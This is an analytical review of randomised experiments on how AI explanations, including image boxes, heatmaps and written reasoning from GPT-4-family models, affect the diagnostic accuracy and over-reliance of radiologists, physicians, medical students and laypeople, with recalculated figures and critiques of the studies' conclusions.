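An explanation that points to a place in the image may change how quickly doctors accept the advice. In 2022, researchers randomised 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to see one of two types of explanation from a simulated chest X-ray tool. An image-level explanation was a box around the region that supported the suggested diagnosis. A general explanation showed a typical example of that diagnosis beside the patient's X-ray, with a note that the tool had found the two similar. Radiologists on the research team had prepared both types, so the boxes were tidier than a real model's heatmap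 would be.

Each physician read eight X-rays, six with right advice and two with wrong advice. With right advice, 92.8% of diagnoses were accurate in the group that saw boxes and 85.3% in the group that saw typical examples. With wrong advice, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. At the experiment's mix of right and wrong advice, overall accuracy is 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with examples, and the advantage of boxes comes entirely from the cases where the AI was right.

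The difference when the advice was wrong is too uncertain to interpret. There were only 429 such readings, and a rough calculation that treats them as independent gives a range of 11 points worse to 6 points better for the effect of boxes. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so we can't tell whether boxes and examples were both harmful, both helpful or neither.

The effect on speed was clearer. The researchers measured "simple trust", which was higher the faster a physician's diagnosis matched the advice. Boxes raised it whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, physicians considered it for an average of 19.6 seconds if it came with a box and 23.5 seconds if it came with an example.

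The researchers interpreted this as reliance without verification, which is plausible but goes a little beyond what they measured. Checking one marked place takes less time than comparing two whole X-rays, so physicians who answered quickly may still have checked. But fewer than one in four diagnoses were accurate after wrong advice, so any checking they did was not working well.

When the advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologist physicians only when the tool displayed high confidence, and helped radiologists only when it displayed low confidence. Physicians' confidence in their diagnoses and their ratings of the advice did not differ reliably between boxes and examples.

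*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube et al., 2023) had already found that marking the relevant place on the X-ray helps physicians who are not radiologists, but the experiment gave participants only correct advice.

### Written explanations, heatmaps and both together

Kayser and colleagues tested whether text can supply what heatmaps leave out. Their participants were 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: advice alone, advice with a Grad-CAM heatmap, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The advice was a single finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same classifier produced all the advice.

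A model trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote the text. Each explanation linked the finding to evidence in the image, with details such as location, size and severity, and with about as much hedging as radiologists use. Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. An explanation could rate highly even if the diagnosis was wrong, because it could describe a shadow accurately but attribute it to the wrong disease.

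Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays. When the advice was wrong, however, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap. When the advice was wrong but the text was comparatively well rated, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

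Text explanations also helped participants accept correct advice. When the advice was correct but the explanation was poorly rated, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave text explanations and 63.8% of the time otherwise, so part of the effect of text was to make them agree more often.

Participants still ranked the text explanations first on average and heatmaps last. They thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that chose between these displays by asking its doctors would probably pick the text explanations, which had the worst results when the model's advice was wrong.

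Combining text and heatmaps gave the highest accuracy, but only when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, meaning a good explanation for correct advice or a poor one for wrong advice. In those cases, accuracy was about 84% with both, 79% with a heatmap alone, and 77% with text alone or no explanation. When explanation and advice did not match, heatmaps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. The combination lowered it by 3.9 points, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

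These results need some caution because the researchers made many comparisons. After correction for multiple testing, some of the effects were no longer significant, although the gain from combining text and heatmaps in matched cases remained significant. The overreliance on text is a good reason to test written explanations carefully before using them, but I would not treat the 7.3 points as settled.

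Kayser and colleagues tested only text that gives a clinical argument for the diagnosis, such as a sentence about an opacity in the lower lung. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that the Michigan team was wrong to suggest text. A sentence explaining that the score mostly reflects the patient's age would give a reason to reject it, but a model trained on radiology reports can't produce such a sentence, because radiologists don't write about shortcuts in software.

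The participants in *Fool Me Once?* may also have examined heatmaps more closely than clinicians in the *JAMA* study did. After every case, they rated how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right, partly because the researchers wanted them to engage with it. The best-performing 20% also received double pay. Nobody asks this question in ordinary use, so a revealing heatmap might help less there.

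### When the position of a heatmap is informative

A heatmap can help identify wrong advice only if it tends to look different when the advice is wrong. For example, a hypothetical model gives the right answer in 70 cases out of 100, and its heatmap covers the region a clinician would expect in 80% of the cases it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong.

| Heatmap | Advice right | Advice wrong | Share of advice that is right |
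|---|---|---|---|
| Well placed | 56 | 15 | 79% |
| Misplaced | 14 | 15 | 48% |

When the heatmap is misplaced, the chance that the advice is right falls from 70% to 48%. This is a good reason to look at the X-ray again, but not to reject the advice automatically, since almost half of it is still right. Kayser and colleagues found some support for using heatmaps this way. When participants correctly disagreed with the AI, they rated heatmaps with less correct information as more useful. They did not rate text explanations this way.

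Now suppose the heatmap is well placed in 80% of cases whether the advice is right or wrong. The chance that the advice is right then stays at 70% wherever the heatmap falls, and any confidence a clinician gains from a well-placed heatmap is false assurance. Heatmaps are likely to be equally well placed for right and wrong advice when the competing diagnoses affect the same part of the lung. In one of Kayser and colleagues' cases, the AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the lung's air sacs). The radiologists had rated its explanations highly, and participants who saw them were more inclined to agree with the wrong advice.

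The age model would sometimes be right, since some patients over 80 do have pneumonia. But if its heatmaps fell on the bones for every patient, their position could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The heatmaps could still reveal that the model should not have been diagnosing pneumonia at all. That is much easier to recognise from hundreds of heatmaps than from three, so they may be more useful to the engineers who check a model before a hospital installs it than to a doctor with one patient.

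Showing the location also doesn't help much when the AI finds the right abnormality but draws the wrong conclusion from it. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports on radiologists who used several explanation displays for cancer staging, which describes how far a tumour has spread. One display let them verify individual lesions and detect local errors, but it didn't let them evaluate how the AI got from the lesions to a stage. The radiologists put the most trust in the display that best fitted their usual clinical reasoning, which would be a problem if they also trusted it when the stage was wrong.

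A model that relies on a shortcut can still produce a well-placed heatmap. Jabbour and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose data contain an unusually high rate of heart failure among patients with pacemakers. A model trained on those data might detect the pacemaker instead of the disease. A pacemaker's leads run into the heart, and an enlarged heart is a sign of heart failure, so a coarse patch over the heart would look right whether the model was detecting the pacemaker or the disease. To find out which, someone would have to erase the leads from the image and run the model again.

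## Written reasoning from language models: two experiments with different conclusions

The written explanations that Kayser and colleagues tested came from a model that described X-rays in the style of a radiology report. General-purpose language models can write longer arguments for a diagnosis that combine the patient's history, symptoms and scans. Two research teams have compared such arguments with shorter advice. One concluded that written reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors, and the other that it makes those errors more convincing.

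### Radiologists with three kinds of GPT-4 advice

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report the more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of teaching cases, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list, and only a fully correct diagnosis counted. The experiment ran in late 2025, but the advice came from an early-2024 version of GPT-4, which newer models have long since outperformed.

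The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups:

- 24 had no advice.
- 24 saw a short answer, which GPT-4 wrote when told simply to diagnose the patient.
- 30 saw a differential diagnosis, here a list of five conditions in order of likelihood, with a comment on each.
- 23 saw a chain-of-thought explanation, which GPT-4 wrote when told to diagnose the patient and explain step by step.

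Accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher with chain-of-thought explanations than with no advice (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the short answer (5.0 points) and the differential diagnosis (2.5 points) could each be due to chance. The chain-of-thought group scored 7.2 points higher than the short-answer group, but the interval was wide (0.3 to 14.2) because each group had so few radiologists. After adjustment for experience, IT skills and similar characteristics, this advantage was 7.0 points and the interval included zero.

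Spitzer and colleagues also adjusted for decision time, the length of the advice and the length of the radiologists' answers, which reduced the advantage over the short answer to 2.5 points. This probably overcorrects, because length is one of the differences between the formats.

The short answers also gave reasons, so the experiment compared brief arguments with longer ones rather than an explanation with none. The short answers averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for chain of thought. In the published example, a woman has a mass in a blind eye and further masses in her liver. The short answer moves from the eye to the liver and concludes that she has metastatic cancer, probably from the eye. The chain-of-thought output names the diagnosis in its first sentence and then lists six supporting points. GPT-4 writes its text in order, so those points can't have helped it reach the diagnosis.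 One of the six is labeled "pathological confirmation". Surgeons did remove the eye partly to obtain tissue, but the case description doesn't include what the tissue showed.

### Where the extra correct diagnoses came from

Spitzer and colleagues think chain of thought worked because radiologists could judge each step, follow the advice when the reasoning was sound and override it when it wasn't. If so, radiologists should have followed wrong diagnoses less often with chain of thought than with the short answer.

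| Format | GPT-4's own diagnosis right | Followed right diagnosis, sound explanation | Followed right diagnosis, flawed explanation | Followed wrong diagnosis, flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 of 20 | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Differential (first item) | 13 of 20 | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 16 of 20 | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Participants in the two groups followed wrong diagnoses almost equally often. GPT-4's own accuracy did differ, at 80% with the chain-of-thought prompt and 75% with the plain one.

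The chain-of-thought group's 7.2-point advantage came almost entirely from cases GPT-4 diagnosed correctly, as can be calculated from the percentages and group sizes. The 23 radiologists in that group saw a correct diagnosis in 16 cases each and followed about 340 of these 368, which alone gave them correct answers in 73.9% of all their cases. The 24 in the short-answer group saw a correct diagnosis in 15 cases each and followed about 320 of 360, which gave them correct answers in 66.7% of all their cases. The difference between these two rates is 7.2 points, equal to the whole advantage.

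About 4.4 of the 7.2 points arose because GPT-4 was right in one more case, and about 2.8 because radiologists followed correct advice slightly more often. The 4.4 figure is a little too high, since some radiologists would have diagnosed the extra case correctly even if GPT-4's advice had been wrong.

A radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis must still find the right one. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the chain-of-thought group must have scored below 80%. These radiologists could therefore have answered correctly in at most about 30% of the cases where the advice was wrong, even though they rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses.

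Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from that of GPT-4's accuracy. In a regression that controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, radiologists' odds of answering correctly were still about 1.7 times as high with chain of thought as with the short answer. The format may have some effect of its own. But radiologists could produce this result by accepting more correct advice, without getting better at rejecting wrong advice.

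In another check, the researchers kept only the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy in these cases was 94.0% with chain of thought, 95.8% with the differential, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% with no advice, and they found no significant effect of chain of thought. They note that this check excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and accuracy this high suggests GPT-4 was right in nearly all of them. If so, the check provides little evidence about whether explanations help people catch errors.

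When a correct diagnosis came with a flawed explanation, the chain-of-thought group followed it 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the explanation was sound. Someone who checked the reasoning step by step might have hesitated over a faulty step. The short-answer group was more hesitant when the explanation was flawed. The comparison is weak because the sound and flawed explanations belonged to different patients, but it does not support the idea that chain of thought led to closer checking.

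The experiment doesn't establish whether chain of thought helped the radiologists with errors. They gave no diagnosis before they saw the advice, so their relative self-reliance can't be calculated. The numbers are also small. Counting all wrong diagnoses, including those with sound explanations, the chain-of-thought group followed 28 of 92 and the short-answer group about 34 of 120. According to a rough calculation that treats these cases as independent, the true rate of following errors could be anywhere from 10 percentage points lower with chain of thought to 14 points higher.

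### Why the differential misled more often

The clearest result on wrong advice comes from the list of five conditions. In the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it 80.0% of the time when its explanation was flawed and 63.3% when the explanation was sound.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so the reader stops considering other possibilities. That could explain errors in the four cases where the right diagnosis was missing from the list. In the other three cases, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Even if every override had occurred in these three cases, radiologists would still have chosen the wrong first item over the right second one at least four times in ten.

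GPT-4's comments on the listed conditions may have contributed. In the published example, GPT-4 gives a reason for its first choice and then explains why each of the other four conditions is less likely. If the right answer is listed second, the reader may therefore find an argument against it.

Some of the wrong first choices may also have been close to the correct diagnosis. The patient in the example had a melanoma of the eye, and the list began with metastatic carcinoma, a different kind of cancer that had spread. A radiologist might accept that more easily than a wildly wrong diagnosis, whatever the format. GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, so differences between those errors could explain part of the gap between 80% and 30%.

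### Students with and without GPT-4o's reasons

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in the preprint *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. In their experiment, 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a teaching hospital in Wuhan each answered 15 exam questions, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each question described a patient and offered five drugs. GPT-4o supplied the advice and was right on 73.4% of the question bank. The students averaged 61.7% on ten similar questions without help.

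For each question, a student divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, saw GPT-4o's advice and then divided the points again. The payment rule made it most profitable to report honest beliefs. About half the students saw only the recommendation, and the others also saw GPT-4o's medical reasoning. This is a cleaner test of explanations than the radiology experiment because both groups received equally accurate recommendations from the same model.

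Khanna and colleagues define accuracy as the probability a student gave to the right drug. When GPT-4o was right, accuracy was 93.7% with explanations and 87.4% without, a gain of 6.3 points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 7.7). When it was wrong, accuracy was 9.4% with explanations and 14.3% without, a loss of 4.9 points (1.8 to 8.0).

Because the students recorded a first answer, the results also show who gained and who lost:

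| Student's first choice | GPT-4o's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance describe the cases in the second and third rows, although Khanna and colleagues measured shifts in probability rather than changes of answer. Explanations increased students' shift away from a wrong drug by about 14 points, and their shift away from a right one by about the same amount. The advice itself caused most of the harm in the third row, since students who had started with the right drug gave it a probability of only 35.7% after wrong advice without an explanation.

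Students who saw an explanation were also more certain when the advice was wrong. The researchers measured certainty by squaring the five probabilities and adding them up, which gives 0.2 for an even spread and 1 for complete certainty. After wrong advice, the average was 0.840 without an explanation and 0.886 with one. The students with explanations were also less accurate, so their added certainty was false assurance.

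### A model of how an explanation changes belief

Khanna and colleagues explain these results with an extension of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For a single recommendation, the calculation has five steps:

1. Start with the probability the student gives each drug before the advice.
2. Multiply the recommended drug's probability by 0.73, the chance that GPT-4o recommends a drug when it is the right one.
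3. Multiply each other drug's probability by 0.0675. If one of those drugs is right, GPT-4o errs with probability 0.27, and the model assumes that it is equally likely to pick any of the four wrong drugs.
4. If there is an explanation, multiply the recommended drug's result by a persuasiveness weight greater than 1.
5. Divide each result by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

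In symbols, if *p* is the student's first probability for the recommended drug and *w* is the persuasiveness weight:

New probability of the recommended drug = (*p* × 0.73 × *w*) ÷ (*p* × 0.73 × *w* + (1 − *p*) × 0.0675)

The weight *w* is e^(λ*q*), where *q* is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly the student responds to good explanations. Without an explanation, *w* is 1 and the formula is ordinary Bayes' rule.

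Suppose a student gives drug A a 60% chance of being right and each of the other four drugs 10%, and GPT-4o recommends drug B. Without an explanation, B rises to 55% and A falls to 30%. With an explanation that has a weight of 2, B rises to 71% and A falls to 20%. The explanation therefore adds 16 points to the student's accuracy if B is right and removes 10 if A is right. The student responds the same way in both cases, because the student can't tell from the explanation which drug is right.

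Khanna and colleagues argue that good explanations from GPT-4o are no more common with right answers than with wrong ones. If they were, a weight above 1 would be sensible. GPT-4o generates its reasons from the question and its own answer, with no information about whether the answer is right, and it can produce fluent medical reasoning either way. They contrast this with a 2024 study by Graeber and colleagues, in which people's explanations to each other were richer and more persuasive when their answers were right. People who are unsure tend to hesitate and hedge, which gives the listener a clue that the answer may be wrong.

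The argument is plausible but has a gap. A model can write a weaker explanation when it is wrong, even if it can't detect the error, because it makes more mistakes on unusual patients, where the standard reasons fit less well. An attentive reader might notice the poor fit. Khanna and colleagues assume that explanations for right and wrong answers are equally good. The results are consistent with that assumption, but also with small differences in quality that students missed.

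The researchers also reversed the calculation to find how accurate GPT-4o would need to be for a student's change of belief to be reasonable.

| | Implied accuracy when GPT-4o was right | Implied accuracy when GPT-4o was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| With explanation | 88.2% | 79.2% |

Khanna and colleagues emphasise that students treated the AI with explanations as 15.2 points more accurate than its true 73%. Most of that excess was there without explanations, which added only 4.3 points when the advice was right and 3.4 when it was wrong. The gap between right and wrong advice was slightly wider with explanations (9.0 points) than without them (8.1), so by this measure students shown explanations were no worse at discounting wrong advice.

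The preprint nevertheless concludes that explanations impaired students' ability to tell good advice from bad, because explanations increased the total movement in students' beliefs more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. But a student whose first answer agrees with the advice has little room to move, and this happens more often when the advice is right. The larger increase for wrong advice therefore shows that explanations have more influence where students disagree with the advice, not that students became worse at telling good advice from bad.

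### Probabilities beside the reasons

Khanna and colleagues tested whether showing the model's uncertainty would help. They gave about half the students a single recommendation and the others GPT-4o's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for atorvastatin and 30% for fenofibrate, two drugs that lower blood fats.

| Format | Accuracy when GPT-4o was right | Accuracy when GPT-4o was wrong |
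|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| Single recommendation with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Probabilities with explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

When GPT-4o was wrong, students did 6.6 points worse if an explanation was added to its probabilities, and 3.1 points worse if one was added to a single recommendation. The researchers conclude that showing probabilities amplifies the harm. They think a figure of 70% leaves a student in some doubt, which a convincing explanation then removes.

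After wrong advice, students who saw probabilities with explanations were still more accurate than students who saw a single recommendation with an explanation (11.6% versus 7.3%). Probabilities therefore gave some protection, although adding explanations removed much of it. If a designer has already decided to show explanations, removing the probabilities would not protect students from errors. Keeping them, however, lowered accuracy by about four percentage points when GPT-4o was right.

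Explanations may not do more harm with probabilities. The two losses differ by 3.5 points, but their standard errors (2.4 and 2.1) imply a standard error of about 3.2 for the difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

The probability format also provided extra information by including a second drug that might be right when the first was wrong. In the preprint's example, GPT-4o's explanation gives a reason to prioritize atorvastatin over fenofibrate. Like the differential diagnoses that the radiologists saw, this shows the reader an alternative alongside a reason to dismiss it.

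GPT-4o's confidence was not very useful either. When it was more than 85% confident, it was right 74.4% of the time, barely above its overall accuracy of 73.4%.

### The break-even accuracy

The two main effects combine into a net effect once we know how often the advice is right:

Net effect = 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 percentage points

If both effects stayed the same at any model accuracy *a*, the gains and losses from showing explanations would cancel out when *a* × 6.3 = (1 − *a*) × 4.9, which gives *a* = 4.9 ÷ 11.2, or about 44%. Few hospitals would consider a model that is wrong more than half the time, so explanations would nearly always be worth showing if average accuracy were all that mattered.

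That calculation gives points lost and points gained equal weight. At GPT-4o's accuracy, the net effect falls to zero if a point lost matters about 3.5 times as much as a point gained. This could happen if, for example, explained errors led to dangerous prescriptions while the gains mostly replaced one adequate drug with a better one.

The two effects also depend on how often the user is right without help. The figures by first choice imply that students had started with the right drug in about 59% of the cases GPT-4o got right and 31% of those it got wrong. If a more expert group started with the right drug in 90% and 60% of these cases, respectively, and responded to explanations as the students did, explanations would raise their accuracy by only 1.9 points when the AI was right and lower it by 9.2 when it was wrong. The break-even accuracy would be about 83%, and GPT-4o's explanations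 would lower average accuracy by about one point. Real experts may well resist wrong explanations better than students do, but the calculation shows that explanations that help students on average could make their supervisors less accurate.

The experiment's results hint at this. Among students who began more accurate but less confident than most, explanations added 3.6 points when GPT-4o was right and removed 12.4 when it was wrong, for a net loss of 0.7. Less accurate but confident students had a net gain of 9.9. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and the 12.4 has a standard error of 4.9, so the exact figures are not reliable.

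All these figures come from the December 2025 version of the preprint. Another version, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 points in what appears to be the same experiment. It reports a net gain of 3.2 points, but that gain and loss would produce a net gain of about 1.9 points and a break-even accuracy of about 52%.

Khanna and colleagues also put a dollar value on explanations. They multiply the net effect by 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and $11,000 per diagnostic error, and report $1.82 billion a year for showing explanations to everyone and $2.59 billion for showing them only to less competent users. They extrapolate from students' answers to exam questions about drugs to diagnoses by working doctors around the world. The calculation also appears to contain an error, because 500 million × $11,000 × 3.3% is about $182 billion, a hundred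 times the published $1.82 billion. The error doesn't affect the preprint's ranking of the two policies, but that ranking depends on the uncertain subgroup results.

### Explanations written to mislead

A third experiment tested explanations designed to be wrong. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Thirty-seven students saw no explanation, 37 saw correct AI-generated explanations and 37 saw misleading ones, according to *Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026). The misleading explanations often started from accurate premises and reached a wrong conclusion, so a student who checked only the stated facts could have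 found nothing wrong.

Average accuracy was 21% with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. Teng and colleagues conclude that the harm from misleading explanations is larger and more robust than the benefit from correct ones.

The questions seem to have been far too hard for these students. An accuracy of 21% is about what guessing would produce with five options. Solan reports that in 25% of the control group's errors, students chose the option that the misleading explanations promoted, which is also what random choice among the four wrong options would produce. The trial therefore tested people who had almost no knowledge with which to judge an explanation.

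Correct explanations didn't help the students, which is puzzling. In the misleading group, 70% of errors were the option that the explanation promoted, so these students chose it in about 64% of all questions. If students had followed correct explanations as readily, they would have scored over 60%, not 23%. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial on the trial, mention evidence that ready-made answers can lead to shallower learning, but that wouldn't prevent a student from choosing the answer that an explanation supported.

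One possible reason is that the correct explanations covered the relevant medicine without clearly pointing to an option, while each misleading one pointed to a particular wrong option. If so, the explanations differed in how clearly they pointed to an answer as well as in whether they were true, and the trial's asymmetry would not apply to a tool that always names its answer. GPT-4o did that in the study by Khanna and colleagues, where students gained a lot from correct advice.

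Both correct and misleading explanations raised students' confidence. On a three-point scale, it averaged 1.42 without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students given correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. But those given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so a supervisor could not have used their confidence to decide which answers to check.

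### How far the differences explain the results

The two main experiments differ more in their conclusions than in their data. In both, written reasoning led people to accept more correct advice. Radiologists followed about 92% of GPT-4's correct diagnoses when it showed its chain of thought and 89% when it gave only a short answer, and students gave the right drug 6.3 points more when GPT-4o supported it with reasons. When the advice was wrong, the students did worse with reasons, while the radiologists showed no detectable change. However, the radiologists' figures are uncertain enough to be consistent with either a loss like the students' or a moderate benefit.

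The conclusions differ partly because the teams emphasized different results. Spitzer and colleagues focused on average accuracy, which rose. Average accuracy also rose among the students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, but that team focused on how the results differed between right and wrong advice. If they had reported only the average, their experiment would have looked like a modest success for explanations.

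Small harms are also easier to detect with the students' probabilities than with the radiologists' typed diagnoses. A student who lowers the probability of the right drug from 36% to 21% has lost accuracy, even if the student already favored another drug. A radiologist whose belief in the right diagnosis weakens by the same amount may still type the same answer, and the experiment would record no change.

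The two experiments also used different control conditions. Khanna and colleagues compared reasoned advice with a bare recommendation, while many of the short answers in the radiology experiment already contained some reasoning. If most of an explanation's persuasive effect comes from the first sentence or two, extending it from 63 words to 189 might add little harm.

Experience may help explain the different results on wrong advice, but it can't have been sufficient protection, because the radiologists' resistance to errors disappeared when the advice came as a list. Radiologists could compare GPT-4's claims with the scans in front of them, and they knew what the described conditions usually look like. The students had less to compare a claim with, and those in the trial by Teng and colleagues had almost nothing. In Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic reasoning with and without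 AI*, students at a similarly early stage gained most from AI where their own accuracy was weakest, but they did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence.

The experiments can't show how much experience contributed to their different conclusions, because the tasks differed as well as the participants. Students chose from five drugs after committing to a first answer, while radiologists typed a diagnosis with the advice already on the screen. To separate the effect of experience from that of the task, an experiment has to show people with different training the same explanations for the same cases. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes such an experiment on skin conditions, in which wrong explanations misled laypeople but physicians' accuracy remained steady.

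## The same explanations given to laypeople and primary care physicians

The skin experiment that Columbia DBMI describes, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested the same four displays on 623 laypeople, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. It only partly compares people with different training, because the physicians and students diagnosed the same set of conditions while the laypeople had an easier task.

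The figures in this section come from the December 2025 preprint. The final article appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its lead author has quoted two results for laypeople, a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%, and both match the preprint.

### Two tasks, four displays and two orders

Each layperson looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. A tutorial had taught them the usual warning signs, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. The AI was right about 10 of the 12, close to its real accuracy.

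The physicians and students also saw 12 photographs each, but they had to type in up to three possible diagnoses without a patient history. Ten of the photographs showed eczema, pityriasis rosea (a rash), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that appears in the skin. The AI was right about eight of those ten.

Each participant saw one of four displays:

- The prediction alone, with the model's confidence.
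- The prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap.
- The prediction with three similar photographs from the training data, all of which had the diagnosis that the model had predicted.
- The prediction with a written explanation from an early-2024 version of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images.

Xu and colleagues used their own image model to make the diagnosis, then prompted GPT-4V to give the reasons for it in short bullet points, listing only signs it was certain of and adding nothing else. The text therefore couldn't be a faithful explanation of the image model's output, and GPT-4V had no way to flag a wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have produced a confident tone.

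The researchers also randomised when participants saw the AI's advice. In the person-first order, participants made a diagnosis, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. In the AI-first order, they saw the advice from the start, made a diagnosis and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden.

### Laypeople followed written explanations most

Average lay accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

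| Display | All cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations gave laypeople the best average results, but also the worst results when the AI was wrong. Compared with showing the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own. But the gap between results with right and wrong advice was 11.3 points wider with written explanations (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6), which is reasonable evidence that the text made laypeople follow the AI more.

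If those two effects did not depend on the model's accuracy, written explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. For the medical students in Wuhan, the threshold was about 44%.

Losses were larger than gains partly because laypeople started with more right answers than wrong ones. If their unaided accuracy was about 70% whether or not the AI was right, laypeople given written explanations corrected about 44% of their wrong answers and gave up about 30% of their right ones. With the prediction alone, they corrected about 28% and gave up about 21%.

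Most of the average improvement came from fewer false alarms. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. Someone using such a tool at home would probably worry less about harmless moles but be hardly any better at recognising a cancer.

One of the preprint's examples shows how a written explanation could mislead a careful reader. The image model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. The tutorial had just taught participants to look for asymmetry, so someone who checked the photograph might well have agreed. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

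Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was rated highly, the change in laypeople's accuracy was 12 points worse with text than with a heatmap (1 to 23). When the AI was right but its explanation was rated poorly, laypeople gained about 9 points more from text than from similar photographs, and about 11 points more than from heatmaps. The preprint reports many such comparisons, so the individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. Kayser and colleagues found a similar pattern with chest X-rays.

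### Physicians with right and wrong advice

Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and the right diagnosis was among their three choices 16.1% of the time. With AI, the first figure rose by 21.5 percentage points and the second by 43.5.

The preprint's tables report each display's overall gain and the gap between its effects with right and wrong advice. Because the AI was right in eight of the ten main cases, the two effects can be calculated from those figures. For the prediction alone, the overall gain was 25.8 points and the gap was 34.9:

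Change when the AI was right = 25.8 + 0.2 × 34.9 = 32.8

Change when the AI was wrong = 32.8 − 34.9 = −2.1

The same calculation gives approximate figures for the other displays:

| Display | All main cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +25.8 | +33 | −2 |
| Heatmap | +21.6 | +27 | 0 |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 | +26 | 0 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | +22 | 0 |

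Xu and colleagues likewise report changes of 0 to 2.1 points after wrong advice, none significant. They conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the AI's errors.

The overall gains would be smaller in practice. The researchers selected photographs so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time, but in testing, their model's accuracy averaged 47.8% across the four main conditions.

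### Why the prediction alone came out ahead

Zewe's statement in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone is true only of the average for their first choices. Even there, the 8.1-point lead over written explanations could be due to chance (the interval runs from 20.7 points ahead to 4.4 behind). On the three-choice measure, heatmaps did best, with a gain of 48.8 points, compared with 45.0 for the prediction alone, 43.8 for similar photographs and 36.9 for written explanations. Written explanations came last on both measures.

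Xu told Zewe that clinicians compare the AI's answer with a diagnosis they have already formed, and that their training lets them spot a bad explanation. That might explain why they resisted wrong advice, but written explanations did worse when the AI was right.

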